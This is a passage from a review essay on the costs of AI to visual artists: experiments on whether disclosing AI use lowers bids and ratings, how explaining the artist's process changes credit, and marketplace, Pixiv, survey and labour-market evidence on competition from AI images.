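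Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, found no significant relationship between how people rated the style of AI-written answers and what they bid for access to them. That conflicts with Abel and Johnson's finding that better-rated fiction attracted higher offers. Karim's 117 participants were judging text for academic, professional and personal use, where style may matter less than in a story. A sample of that size could also miss a modest relationship.

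East Carolina University's June 2026 announcement, *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art*, reports that people responded to human and AI art with similar emotions but gave the human art greater worth. This supports the finding that people consider human art more valuable, which nobody in this debate denies. But the announcement describes perceived value and doesn't mention payment, so it has little bearing on whether they would spend more on it.

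### How small a penalty could go unnoticed

Finding no significant difference is only informative if the experiment was large enough to detect one. For two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest standardised difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

In the laboratory auctions, the standard deviation of bids was 2.33, which gives the following figures in money if the larger study's bids are equally spread out:

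| Experiment | People per condition | Smallest *d* likely to be detected | In money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and Johnson, story | About 327 | 0.22 | About 3 cents |
| Lane and colleagues, laboratory | 60 (planned) | 0.51 | About £1.19 |
| Heinrich and colleagues, online | 252 (planned) | 0.25 | About 58p |

If the average bid were £4, the laboratory study could easily have missed a penalty of a quarter of the price, which an artist living on sales would certainly notice. The study had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a *d* of 0.25, the effect that the researchers later designed the online study to find.

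The laboratory auctions are better evidence against a large penalty. In the rating studies by Bellaiche and colleagues and by Horton and colleagues, an AI label lowered people's judgments of a work's worth, with an effect size (*d*) of about 0.6. If bids had fallen as much, the laboratory study would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the drop.

But those studies also differ in what each participant saw. The people who rated pictures saw AI and human labels side by side, and Horton and colleagues showed that this contrast widens the gap. Each bidder saw only one kind of work, so the gap might have been smaller even if bidders had only given opinions. Abel and Johnson's experiment avoids this problem because each participant saw one label, and both rated the story and made an offer for it. It is the best evidence that a penalty can appear in ratings but be much smaller, or absent,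 in payment, though it tested fiction rather than pictures.

### From an A5 print to an artist's prices

The low stakes of these experiments are a bigger limitation than the choice of participants. None of the experiments offered an object that people buy as serious art. Students may differ from art buyers, but Abel and Johnson used a sample that matched the US population on age, gender and race, and found that the label's effect did not vary significantly with age, education or familiarity with AI.

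A print a researcher orders from a file lacks much of what people value in an original. Newman and Bloom's work on originals and copies suggests that buyers care about the artist's physical contact with the object. The human artists in the auctions had not touched the prints or mugs, so the human-made goods did not have this advantage. An oil painting has it, and a co-created painting would too if the artist had applied the paint.

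Resale raises a separate difficulty. People don't buy A5 prints as investments, so bidders need only consider their own taste. A collector spending thousands also has to consider what the next buyer will think. Collectors who don't object to AI could still offer less for a co-created work if they expect others to object. In that case, ratings given with no money at stake would matter after all, as a sign of what future buyers might say.

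Privacy could also matter. Abel and Johnson point out that their participants decided alone, whereas people sometimes pay more for human work to show others what they value. A picture on a living-room wall gives its owner a better chance to do that than a short story read on a screen.

The lack of a known artist limits the text experiment less than the auctions. Abel and Johnson's label replaced an acclaimed author with ChatGPT, about as big a change of author as a label can make, and offers barely changed. But both groups had read Brown's biography and expected a story like Brown's, so they may have credited the AI version with some of Brown's prestige too. The auctions involved no living artist with a following, so they cannot show how loyal buyers would respond if an artist they collect began using AI.

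These experiments also didn't measure whether people admired the artist less, so they don't contradict Messer's finding that people admired painters less when they used AI. An artist could keep selling at the same price and still lose prizes, commissions or teaching work that depend on reputation.

Even an accurate measure of the average bid would not show how much disclosure lowers the price, because that depends on which bidders object to AI. In the invented auction above, the average bid is £5.25 and the print sells for £6. If Carla and Dev learn that the print was co-created with AI and bid nothing, the average falls to £3.75, but Ana still wins and pays £6. If only Ben objects and bids nothing, the average also falls to £3.75, but Ana pays £4 and the artist loses £2, because Ben's bid had set the price.

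## The case that the cost depends on how AI was used and explained

The bidders in that example reacted only to the fact that AI had a part in the print. A third view is that people mind the software mainly because they think it replaced the artist's control over the work and reasons for making it. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* lists intention and effort among the qualities people look for when deciding whether something is art. A label such as "made with AI" gives no information about either, so people have to guess. When Messer described AI only as an assistant, participants still put the artist's share of control at about half. If low guesses like that cause the penalty, artists who did more than people assume could reduce it by explaining what they did.

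However, better wording can only help an artist who has something to describe. For example, someone who typed one prompt into a commercial generator can't truthfully claim to have trained a model. Many of the experiments below compare different ways of using AI, so they are as much about how artists should work as about what they should disclose.

### Training a model and stating a purpose

Messer tested this view in Experiment 2, published in 2024, with 116 people. Each person read one of three descriptions of an artist who paints landscapes with the help of AI. In the simplest, the artist prompts a commercial image generator, selects a suitable image and paints it on canvas. The second adds that the artist trained the AI on a selection of the artist's own pictures, which should signal control. The third keeps that detail and adds that the artist wants to see nature through the eyes of the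 machine and combine its perspective with a human one.

Ratings of creative authenticity averaged 3.00 out of 7 for the commercial generator, 3.81 when the artist had trained the AI, and 4.32 when the artist also stated a purpose. Perceived effort rose in the same order, from 3.37 to 4.03 to 4.77. Describing both the training and the purpose also raised recognition from 3.10 to 4.06 (*d* = 0.65) and artness from 5.85 to 7.97 out of 10 (*d* = 0.84). Liking did not change significantly.

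Messer concludes that training the AI on the artist's own pictures increases recognition, but reports a significant rise only when the account also stated a purpose for using AI. No participant read an account that gave a purpose without the custom training, so the experiment can't show whether a good reason for using AI would help an artist who works with an ordinary generator.

The null result for liking deserves some caution because each version had only about 39 readers. By the formula in the previous section, Experiment 2 was likely to detect only differences of about *d* = 0.63 or larger. In Experiment 1, an AI composition had lowered liking by about 0.7. Experiment 2 would probably have detected a full recovery of that loss, but could easily have missed a recovery of half.

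Messer estimated through mediation analysis that greater authenticity raised liking by up to 0.78 points out of 10, but liking did not measurably rise. This is another reason to be cautious about the mediation results from Experiment 1.

Experiment 2 also had no version in which the artist worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the explanation made good the whole loss. The nearest substitute is to set its results beside those for all-human work in Messer's other experiments, which used the same questions:

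| Account | Creative authenticity (out of 7) | Recognition (out of 7) | Artness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: commercial generator | 3.00 | 3.10 | 5.85 |
| Experiment 2: own pictures and stated purpose | 4.32 | 4.06 | 7.97 |
| Experiment 1: artist alone | 5.53 | 3.80 | 8.25 |
| Experiment 3: artist alone, work meant as art | 5.95 | 4.09 | 8.85 |

With the fullest explanation, recognition was about as high as for work made without AI, but authenticity was still more than a point lower. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different pictures and different people, and the paintings in Experiment 2 may have been more impressive. Still, it suggests that people can respect a painting made with AI when its use is explained, even if they still doubt that the painting expresses the artist.

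Some artists already work the way Messer's fuller accounts describe. David Young trains a GAN on collections of his own images, selects from the results and paints them in oil. Daniel Ambrosi feeds landscape photographs into a customised version of Google's DeepDream software and adjusts it until the result matches what he had in mind. Messer recommends that artists like these show audiences the training pictures, because audiences otherwise don't see the work of assembling them.

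### Which signs of human work matter

Training a model is beyond many artists, so it would be useful to know whether smaller contributions count. TUM School of Management's *What Makes Human–AI Art Meaningful?* (2026) summarises a paper on this question by Tim Döring and four co-authors, who ran four experiments with more than 900 people in total. They varied what people learned about the collaboration between artist and AI, and found that three things made a work seem more meaningful and more valuable:

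- The artist guided the AI with a detailed, expressive prompt.
- The artist, and not the AI, made the final refinements.
- The artist visibly chose the finished piece from several AI outputs.

Whether the artist prompted the AI with text or with images made no consistent difference.

Who finishes a work matters more than who starts it, according to *In the age of AI, what makes art meaningful?*, an article in The Choice by ESCP, which is published by a co-author's business school. This fits Messer's Experiment 1, where a chatbot's idea did the painting little harm but an image generator's composition did a lot. An artist who sketches by hand and then has software render the final picture may therefore face a larger penalty than one who starts from an AI sketch and finishes by hand, even if both put in the same hours.

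Messer's results also suggest that selecting and finishing the image are not enough to avoid the penalty. In the plainest version in Experiment 2, the artist already selected the image and painted it by hand, but authenticity still averaged only 3.00. The artist in Experiment 1 also combined the AI compositions and painted them by hand, and the penalty remained. The TUM summary gives no effect sizes and no comparison with work made without AI, so it is better evidence of which contributions help than of how much they reduce the penalty. "Valuable" here means judged worth, because the summary mentions no payments. The journal's reference number suggests that Döring and colleagues first submitted the paper in 2024, so some experiments may be older than the publication date implies.

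*Struggle Premium* reports a survey of 70 people, 50 of them students, on what makes an artist's effort most visible. Videos of the work in progress accounted for 23.1% of the answers, the time spent for 15.6% and written explanations for 15.0%. These appear to be shares of all the boxes people ticked, since 23.1% of 70 is not a whole number of people. Respondents rated the importance of imperfection in human art 3.2 out of 5.

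The survey is much weaker evidence than the experiments. The paper concludes that effort cues improve perceptions of AI work, but its questionnaire never asks people to rate the same AI work with and without them. 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human work, but the question described a human work with visible effort and an AI work with no process at all, so a "yes" could reflect a preference for human makers, for visible effort, or for both. Respondents also didn't have to pay anything, and they didn't say how much more they would pay. The survey is a reasonable guide to what people say they notice, so a video of the studio is worth testing in a label experiment.

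### More credit for the artist, but no more liking for the picture

If explanations work by restoring the artist's role, they might raise opinions of the artist but not of the picture. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two studies with 774 people in the UK. Everyone judged the same paintings, which the researchers described as made by hand, with a standard text-to-image generator, or with a generator personalised by training it on the artist's past work.

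People gave the artist significantly more credit for the achievement, and were more willing to call the artist the picture's author, when the generator was personalised than when it was standard. But they did not find the picture more beautiful and were no more willing to call it "true art". In a preprint of the same paper, Khan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also reported that personalisation strengthened the artist's perceived commercial rights to the picture.

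Khan and colleagues' null result for beauty is more convincing than Messer's null result for liking. If they divided people evenly between the two studies and the three descriptions, each description had about 129 readers, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.35. Two separate teams, working about two years apart, have found no evidence that training a model on the artist's own work makes people like the picture more.

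Khan and colleagues seem to disagree with Messer about whether people consider the work art. Messer found a large rise in artness but reports it as significant only for the version that also stated a purpose, whereas Khan and colleagues changed only the generator. Both results would make sense if custom training earns the artist credit but it takes a stated purpose to persuade people that the result is art. An experiment could test this by varying training and purpose separately.

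The effect on credit also appears with text. In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues found that people generally gave more credit for beneficial text to users of a personalised language model than to users of a standard one. Personalisation mostly made no difference to how much they blamed users for harmful text.

Artists may get extra credit for using a personalised model because they have fewer people to share it with. *Laypeople's Egocentric Perceptions of Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports on an AI art competition in which some participants generated images and others judged them. People were most likely to assign authorship and copyright to the user who wrote the prompt and to the artists whose work had trained the model. When artists train a model on their own pictures, they fill both roles. On a scale from 1 (trained on images from the internet) to 10 (trained on the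 artist's images), Messer's readers rated the commercial generator 2.1 and the custom one more than 9. Messer attributes the gain in authenticity to greater control, but some of it could come from relief that the artist had not drawn on other people's work.

Participants in the competition rated their own AI images more highly than other people did, and judged them especially favourably for creativity and effort. Artists who write their own explanations may likewise overestimate how impressive their process will sound to a stranger.

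Explaining the picture itself may increase liking more than explaining how the artist made it. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 127 people 24 paintings, each labelled either "AI-generated" or as the work of a human artist. All 24 came from a recent image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image. About half the participants also read roughly 30 words on each painting, which described what was visible and suggested a possible meaning, as in "The muted grays and bright flecks may evoke stillness or longing." The texts did not mention a maker and were the same under either label.

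Without the texts, people liked AI-labelled paintings 0.40 points less than human-labelled ones on a seven-point scale. With the texts, the gap was 70% smaller, at 0.12 points. The texts raised liking by about half a point for AI-labelled paintings and about a quarter of a point for human-labelled ones, but the increase was statistically significant only for the AI-labelled paintings.

An artist could write such a text for any picture, however it was made. But Wang and colleagues used labels that credited the whole picture to AI. People who learn that a human painter was involved may already be looking for a meaning, so the text might add less. Each person in the study also saw both labels, which tends to widen the gap.

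### When an explanation makes things worse

The studies so far mostly explained what a person had contributed, but explaining how the technology works can have the opposite effect. In *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (Scientific American, 2026), Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich, describes three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants saw 40 landscapes and portraits that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants also read a short text explaining that the algorithm learns from a large dataset of art images with descriptions, such as the artist's name, and then produces new images from prompts.

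People who read the text explaining how the system worked found it less morally acceptable to use AI for such images, especially when someone gained money or prestige from them. In the second experiment, Bara and colleagues told people that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised, but this did not make the images more acceptable to those who knew how the system worked. If explaining the technology upsets an audience, the artist probably can't change their minds by citing a gallery show or a good sale.

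Bara writes that the explanation left the images' aesthetic appeal unchanged, but the abstract of the research paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, lists aesthetic appeal among the measures that fell. The moral finding is therefore firmer than the claim that appeal was unchanged. Since the paper came out in 2025, people have had more time to learn how image generators work. If more of them now already know about training data, the explanation should change their views less.

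Bara's result is compatible with Messer's because the explanations differed. Bara's drew attention to a dataset of other artists' work and did not mention a human who shaped the image, while Messer's drew attention to what the artist did. Bara's images also imitated a named painter, which probably made the reliance on other artists harder to ignore.

Two further results suggest why explanations can raise or lower opinion. In Bara's third experiment, people sorted images and words such as "good" and "bad" under time pressure, and showed no strong automatic preference for human art over AI art. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 126 students rated paintings under human and AI labels. The AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points among students who saw each painting for half a second while memorising a four-digit number, and by 0.45 among those who had at least five seconds and instructions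 to think about the painting's meaning. If the penalty forms mostly when people stop to think, the effect of a longer disclosure depends on whether it leads them to think about the artist's work or someone else's.

### One painting, three statements

Suppose an artist trains an image generator on 300 sketches of an estuary, picks one of the 40 compositions it produces, paints it in oil and reworks the sky. All three of these statements would be true:

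- **Short label:** "Oil on canvas, made with AI."
- **Process statement:** "I trained an image generator on 300 of my own sketches of this estuary. I chose one of its 40 compositions, painted it in oil and reworked the sky by hand."
- **Process and purpose:** the process statement, followed by "I have drawn this place for twenty years, and I wanted to see what a machine that had studied my drawings would find in it."

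People learn from the short label only that AI was used. They have to guess the rest, and many will probably picture a commercial generator. Messer compared a custom-trained model with a standard one, as did Khan and colleagues, which is close to comparing the process statement with that guess. Neither study compared the process statement with the short label for the same co-created work, so the gain from writing the longer statement is an inference.

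The process statement changes three tested factors: whose pictures trained the model, who chose the composition and who finished the painting. The evidence suggests it would raise creative authenticity and credit to the artist, and probably judged worth, without making people like the picture more. The combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the gains from each factor, because a reader already impressed by the 300 sketches may not care that the artist also reworked the sky.

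Stating a purpose changes what people believe about the artist's motive. In Messer's experiment, only the account that included both custom training and a purpose clearly raised recognition and artness. But Messer tested only one purpose, and a less high-minded one, such as finishing more paintings in a year, might do harm. An artist who paints without AI can also state a purpose, and nobody has tested whether the gap between the two artists would narrow if both explained themselves.

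Even the longest statement doesn't mention that artists usually personalise an image generator by adjusting a general model that has already learned from other people's pictures. Saying so would be more honest, but Bara's first experiment suggests it could make the painting less acceptable to some viewers. Khan and colleagues' results don't show whether artists would keep the extra credit if people knew this.

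None of these studies had people bid real money after reading different accounts of what the artist did. An experiment could randomly assign bidders for the same painting to read one of the three statements or none, and then ask them how much they admire the artist. Until then, artists can expect a good explanation to bring them more credit, but they have no evidence that it will raise the price.

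## The case that competition from AI costs artists more than disclosure

Even the best explanation only changes how people receive the artist's own work. A fourth view is that the supply of AI images, labeled or not, affects artists' livelihoods more than this does. Only artists who use AI can suffer a disclosure penalty, but an illustrator who has never used it can still lose a commission when a client generates the picture instead.

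Suppose an illustrator completes 20 commissions a year at £500 each, earning £10,000. If the illustrator disclosed AI use and every client cut the fee by a tenth, income would fall to £9,000. If instead five of the clients switched to AI images, income would fall to £7,500, whether or not the illustrator disclosed AI use. These figures are invented, so they don't show how large the real losses are.

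### A marketplace that let AI images in

Goldberg and Lam (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on sales in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label any image that AI had wholly or partly produced, and the platform suspended the accounts of those it caught lying. It did not allow AI in images featuring real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns.

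That ban gave the researchers a comparison group. Sales before and after the policy can't show what AI did, because demand might have changed anyway. The difference-in-differences method deals with this by subtracting the change in markets that stayed closed to AI:

effect = (after − before, in open markets) − (after − before, in closed markets)

Suppose human artists sell 100 pictures of tennis balls a month before the policy and 60 after it, while sales of pictures of a coffee brand fall from 100 to 90. Tennis-ball pictures would probably have lost 10 sales anyway, so the estimated effect of admitting AI is a loss of 30 sales a month.

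The method assumes that the open and closed markets would have moved in parallel without the policy, and Goldberg and Lam found that they had done so before it. Spillovers are harder to rule out. If artists stopped photographing tennis balls and photographed coffee cups instead, the closed markets would change too and the comparison would be biased. But the results were largely the same when Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to closed markets whose images looked least like those in the open ones.

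Their data covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists, under 1,841 search keywords that they treated as separate markets. In May 2026 Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented revised estimates:

| Monthly outcome in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
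| Artists uploading non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages. Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), an article for Stanford's business school, gives the same estimates unconverted, as increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales.

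The platform charges one price for every image and passes a third of it to the artist, so a 28% fall in sales means roughly a 28% fall in what non-AI images earn. Disclosure would have to cut an artist's prices by 28% to cause the same loss. Abel and Johnson's experiment with a short story ruled out a fall of more than about 15% in what people offered, though the small laboratory auctions of prints could have missed a 25% fall. On these figures, competition seems to cost artists more than disclosure does. But nobody has measured both losses for the same artists, and the sales figure comes from stock images, which may not be comparable to short stories or paintings.

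The loss didn't fall equally on everyone. Sales fell 28% and the number of artists fell 29%, so average sales per artist hardly changed. The artists who stayed could still have sold less than before. Goldberg and Lam think that the artists who left had mostly made weaker images. If those artists had accounted for only 10% of sales, the ones who stayed went from 90% of the old total to 72%, a drop of a fifth. Some of the artists who seem to have left may also have switched to AI and still be selling, since the figures count only people who uploaded non-AI images.

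Part of the decline also came before the platform accepted any AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of artists uploading non-AI images was down by about 16%, and sales of those images by about 13%. Labelled AI images on the platform can't have caused this early drop. Artists may have left in anticipation or in protest, and some buyers may have begun generating their own pictures elsewhere.

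The researchers reported that buyers got better images and more variety. The size of the gain in variety is unclear, since the 2025 paper's introduction gives 28% to 35%, while its main regression implies about 6%. According to Goldberg's more cautious 2026 summary, the AI images cluster closely together, which may limit their value. Human artists responded by moving into niches.

### Attention and competition on Pixiv

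Few buyers of stock images follow the people who make them. Artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, depend much more on an audience. They attract viewers with free pictures, then sell subscriptions or take paid requests. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied how Pixiv changed after 3 October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at anime.

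Kim and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, with comic artists as the comparison group. The generator couldn't reliably draw the same character from panel to panel, as comics require. In November 2022, AI made up about 22% of illustration posts but only 4% of comics. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on the site adopted AI as their main tool, and newcomers posted most of the AI pictures. The newcomers who used AI for illustrations posted about 15 times a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

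After the launch, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they would have if they had followed comic artists' trend. The fall was 14.3% among those who regularly linked to sites where they sold work, and about 15% among the most productive 1%. The less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped these artists with sketches or details, but they can't confirm this with their data. An artist who used AI only for a preliminary sketch would probably count as human here, so the results may include some unidentified co-creators.

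To look for the reasons, the researchers then measured viewers' attention by counting how many people bookmarked each picture each month. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, a much larger drop than in uploads. So an artist who posts as often as before could still find it harder to sell subscriptions.

To measure competition, they compared franchises such as *Pokémon* and *Naruto*, which most artists on Pixiv draw from. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. Where this ratio was 0.1 higher, bookmarks fell by roughly a further 11% and uploads by a little over 1%. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the link with uploads could be (*p* = 0.075). Since bookmarks fell most where AI illustrations were most common, the results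 suggest that these illustrations drew viewers away from human artists. The evidence that competition led artists to post less is weaker.

Illustrators whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI pictures tried to avoid competing with them. Among the most exposed 15%, descriptive tags typical of AI posts had made up about 20% of all the tags they used, and they cut this share by around two percentage points. They also spread their work over more franchises, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a hedge against AI taking over any one of them.

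Artists can upload less work without losing customers. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin studied the art site DeviantArt, which introduced its own image generator in November 2022 and by default allowed artists' work to be used as training data. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works relative to makers of handicrafts. Some may have only wanted to keep their pictures out of the training data, and could have kept selling them elsewhere.

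The Pixiv results also don't cover earnings, and they end in March 2023. Image generators have since become better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may now be less protected from AI competition than they were.

### Lost commissions

Artists who work on commission can lose a job to AI before they have drawn anything. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a paper mainly about AI agents as workers, reviews research on freelance websites. In that research, Hui and colleagues found that image generators significantly reduced both employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic professions, including highly rated freelancers. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% drop in job postings for image creation.

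*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) is more hopeful. It uses the sudden leak of a powerful image generator as a natural experiment on a Chinese platform for commissioned art, and concludes that AI could benefit all sides of the market. But a market can grow while many of the people in it lose work, as the stock-image figures show.

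Recent surveys ask artists directly, mostly in Britain:

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | Reported loss to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | UK illustrators | 46% had lost work |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | About 600 of 3,000 members | 58% had lost commissions |
| UK Comics Creators Research Report | 689 British comics creators | 36% knew or believed they had lost work or income |
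| Carnegie Mellon University researchers, 2025–26 | 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America | 54% said AI had reduced their income |

Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports the illustrators' survey, and the Chinese newspaper Beijing News (2026) adds that the share who had lost work to AI was higher than in 2025. The respondents may not be typical, because illustrators who had lost work had more reason to reply. In *AI and the Future of Illustration*, which appears to be the invitation to this survey, the Association of Illustrators lists reduced fees and imitation of artists' styles among the effects of AI, and says it wants evidence to put before decision-makers.

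The photographers' figures need more care. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, the share who had lost commissions was the same in 2025 and 2026, but the average loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) prints the total loss as "£1,012 million" and converts it to $1.4 million, so the intended figure must be £1.012 million. Dividing that total by £34,900 suggests that the average comes from only about 29 of the roughly 600 photographers who answered. Respondents as a whole also said their income had risen by 10% in a year.

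Hannah Berry, a former UK Comics Laureate, led the comics survey, which The Daily Cartoonist reports in *Cartooning International*. The survey's wording groups people who know they lost work with those who only suspect it. Clients rarely tell artists that they have used AI instead, so many answers to all these surveys must be guesses.

British creators' organisations have used such figures in a joint campaign. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* says their report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, and MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* gives its headline figure of a third of illustrators losing commissions. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* cites two more figures from the report: 37% of illustrators in the Society of Authors had earned less because of AI, and 26% had seen commissions cancelled or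 redirected. The Society published the same two percentages in 2024, so they are probably not new evidence.

The American survey best separates competition from disclosure. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) checked that most respondents were professionals by asking for evidence such as a portfolio. Of the respondents, 85% never used generative AI in their work. Most therefore had no AI use to disclose, yet 80% said that they competed with AI and 90% that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. These answers show that artists can feel a serious loss without any disclosure penalty. The percentages are a poor guide to artists in general, however, because Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts and social media, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI.

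People who use AI can still worry about competing with it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI. Of those 21, 13 also said it was replacing human work. One graphic designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

### Why national earnings data look calmer

If losses on this scale were widespread, they should appear in official statistics. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2025, posted in January 2026) found little sign of them. It compared American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using official data on jobs and households from 2017 to 2024. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others through 2023, and in some estimates rose slightly. In some versions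 of the analysis, employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

The measure of exposure fits visual art badly. It estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could perform or assist with. It doesn't directly measure exposure to image generators, which are illustrators' main competitors. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives scores of 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.28 for craft artists and 0.04 for dancers. The study therefore partly compares composers with dancers.

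Average earnings can also leave out artists who have quit. An illustrator who leaves for an office job no longer counts as a low-earning artist, so the average can hold steady while the profession shrinks. Because the method compares artists with other artists, it would also miss a loss that affected them all equally.

Artists in occupations exposed to AI have worked longer hours since 2022, while their earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then partly fell back. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis suggests that they may be producing more versions and coordinating more without yet being paid for it. If so, some are earning less per hour even though their annual income looks stable.

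Makridis is cautiously optimistic about the results but stresses in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that the estimates are uncertain and cover only the early days of the technology. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a later analysis that looks worse, with 200,000 fewer American creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT. But that total includes many people who aren't artists, and the decline alone doesn't show how many of the losses AI caused. The two findings are compatible, because Makridis asked whether artists exposed to AI did worse than other artists, while the later analysis counted jobs.

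### Competing with AI on quality

In the markets described so far, AI was clearly cheaper and faster. Conlon and Schwardmann also used their computer-game experiment to test whether people at least have better taste. A coding agent built all the games. The human designers had three rounds of instructions to the agent and could play the game between rounds. The AI designer got one attempt, from a standard prompt, and couldn't test the result.

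The AI's games still did better. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for one by an amateur. The 180 creative professionals beat the amateurs on rated quality, but buyers offered less for their games than for the AI's (*d* of about 0.16). Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the professionals had expected their own games to fetch 17 cents more.

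Designers received whatever their buyers offered, so the gap was a real difference in earnings. The gap came from the games themselves, because buyers who weren't told who had designed a game couldn't distinguish the AI's games from the human ones. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones.

This is a warning to artists who expect their judgement to protect them once everyone has the same tools. But buyers in the experiment compared one redesigned game at a time with the basic version, never a human's game with an AI's. The experiment therefore shows that the AI made more valuable games, but not how many sales the human designers would lose. The games also took minutes to make and sold for cents. Conlon and Schwardmann think the results apply best to mid-level creative jobs and are unsure about markets with stars, where buyers care who made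 the work.

### Why labels may not protect human artists

Human artists lost sales or attention on two platforms that labelled AI images. In the marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of human images fell by more than a quarter, even though the platform required labels and gave buyers a filter for AI images. Both kinds of image were the same price, so nobody chose AI to save money. On Pixiv, human illustrators lost attention although every AI post carried a public flag. These results weaken the argument that competition from AI should do little harm because labels will steer people who value AI art less towards human artists.

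Neither study shows that labels are useless. Every market that admitted AI images also required labels, so there is no unlabelled market to compare with, and without labels human artists might have lost even more. Goldberg and Lam suggest that labels may help explain why fewer non-AI artists left markets for pictures of people (about 20%, against 24% elsewhere), but both kinds of market had the same labels. They also give a more likely reason, that pictures of people need a signed release from the model, which is hard to obtain for an AI-generated face.

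Labels can also work as intended and still leave artists worse off. If 100 buyers all used to license human images, and 60 of them now refuse anything labeled as AI while the other 40 don't mind, human artists lose 20% of their sales when half of those 40 find an AI picture that suits them better. Stock images may attract an especially large number of buyers who don't mind, since Messer found that AI assistance harmed the recognition of stock images much less than that of pictures meant as art. And a label can't influence clients who generate pictures privately, because they already know where the pictures came from.

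Stronger measures than a label might help artists more. In May 2023 Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how its filters treat AI work. Kim and colleagues ended their analysis before these changes, so they couldn't test whether the changes helped. They do recommend similar steps, including separate pages for human and AI pictures. Some artists already benefit from buyers who seek out human work. One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

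These studies don't show how large the disclosure penalty is for artists who co-create with AI. The stock-image platform gives the same label to pictures that AI altered slightly and pictures it generated entirely, and the sales figures compare labelled with unlabelled images that differ in many other ways. On Pixiv, recent AI illustrations drew about 63 bookmarks a month and human ones about 75, but that gap could reflect the pictures, their makers' followings or the AI flag. Conlon and Schwardmann isolated the effect of disclosure and detected none, but all the games in their study were made with AI.

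Artists' accounts suggest that the penalty can be severe where clients object to AI. "Being caught with AI art is a death sentence," one scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues, adding that art directors blacklist people for it. Other artists in the survey were under pressure from employers to use AI. Respondents were split about evenly among those whose clients or bosses encouraged its use, discouraged it or did neither. An illustrator who works for publishers that ban AI could therefore lose more by disclosing its use than from competition with AI images, while competition is probably the bigger problem for someone who sells stock pictures of tennis balls.

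## Do results for works labelled AI-made apply to co-created works?

An illustrator weighing that risk needs to know how large the disclosure penalty is for using AI on part of a work. Most label experiments don't test this case, because they tell people that either a human or an AI made the whole work.

One way to get from those results to co-created work is to assume that people discount a work in proportion to the AI's share of it:

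penalty for co-created work = AI's share × penalty for AI-made work

If AI-made work loses 20% of its value and the loss is proportional to AI's share, a co-created work in which AI did 40% of the job loses 8%. But people might treat any use of AI as spoiling the whole work, in which case it loses the full 20%. Messer's results by stage suggest that it also matters which part the AI did. The few experiments with a label for co-created work have had mixed results.

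### What the two-label experiments found

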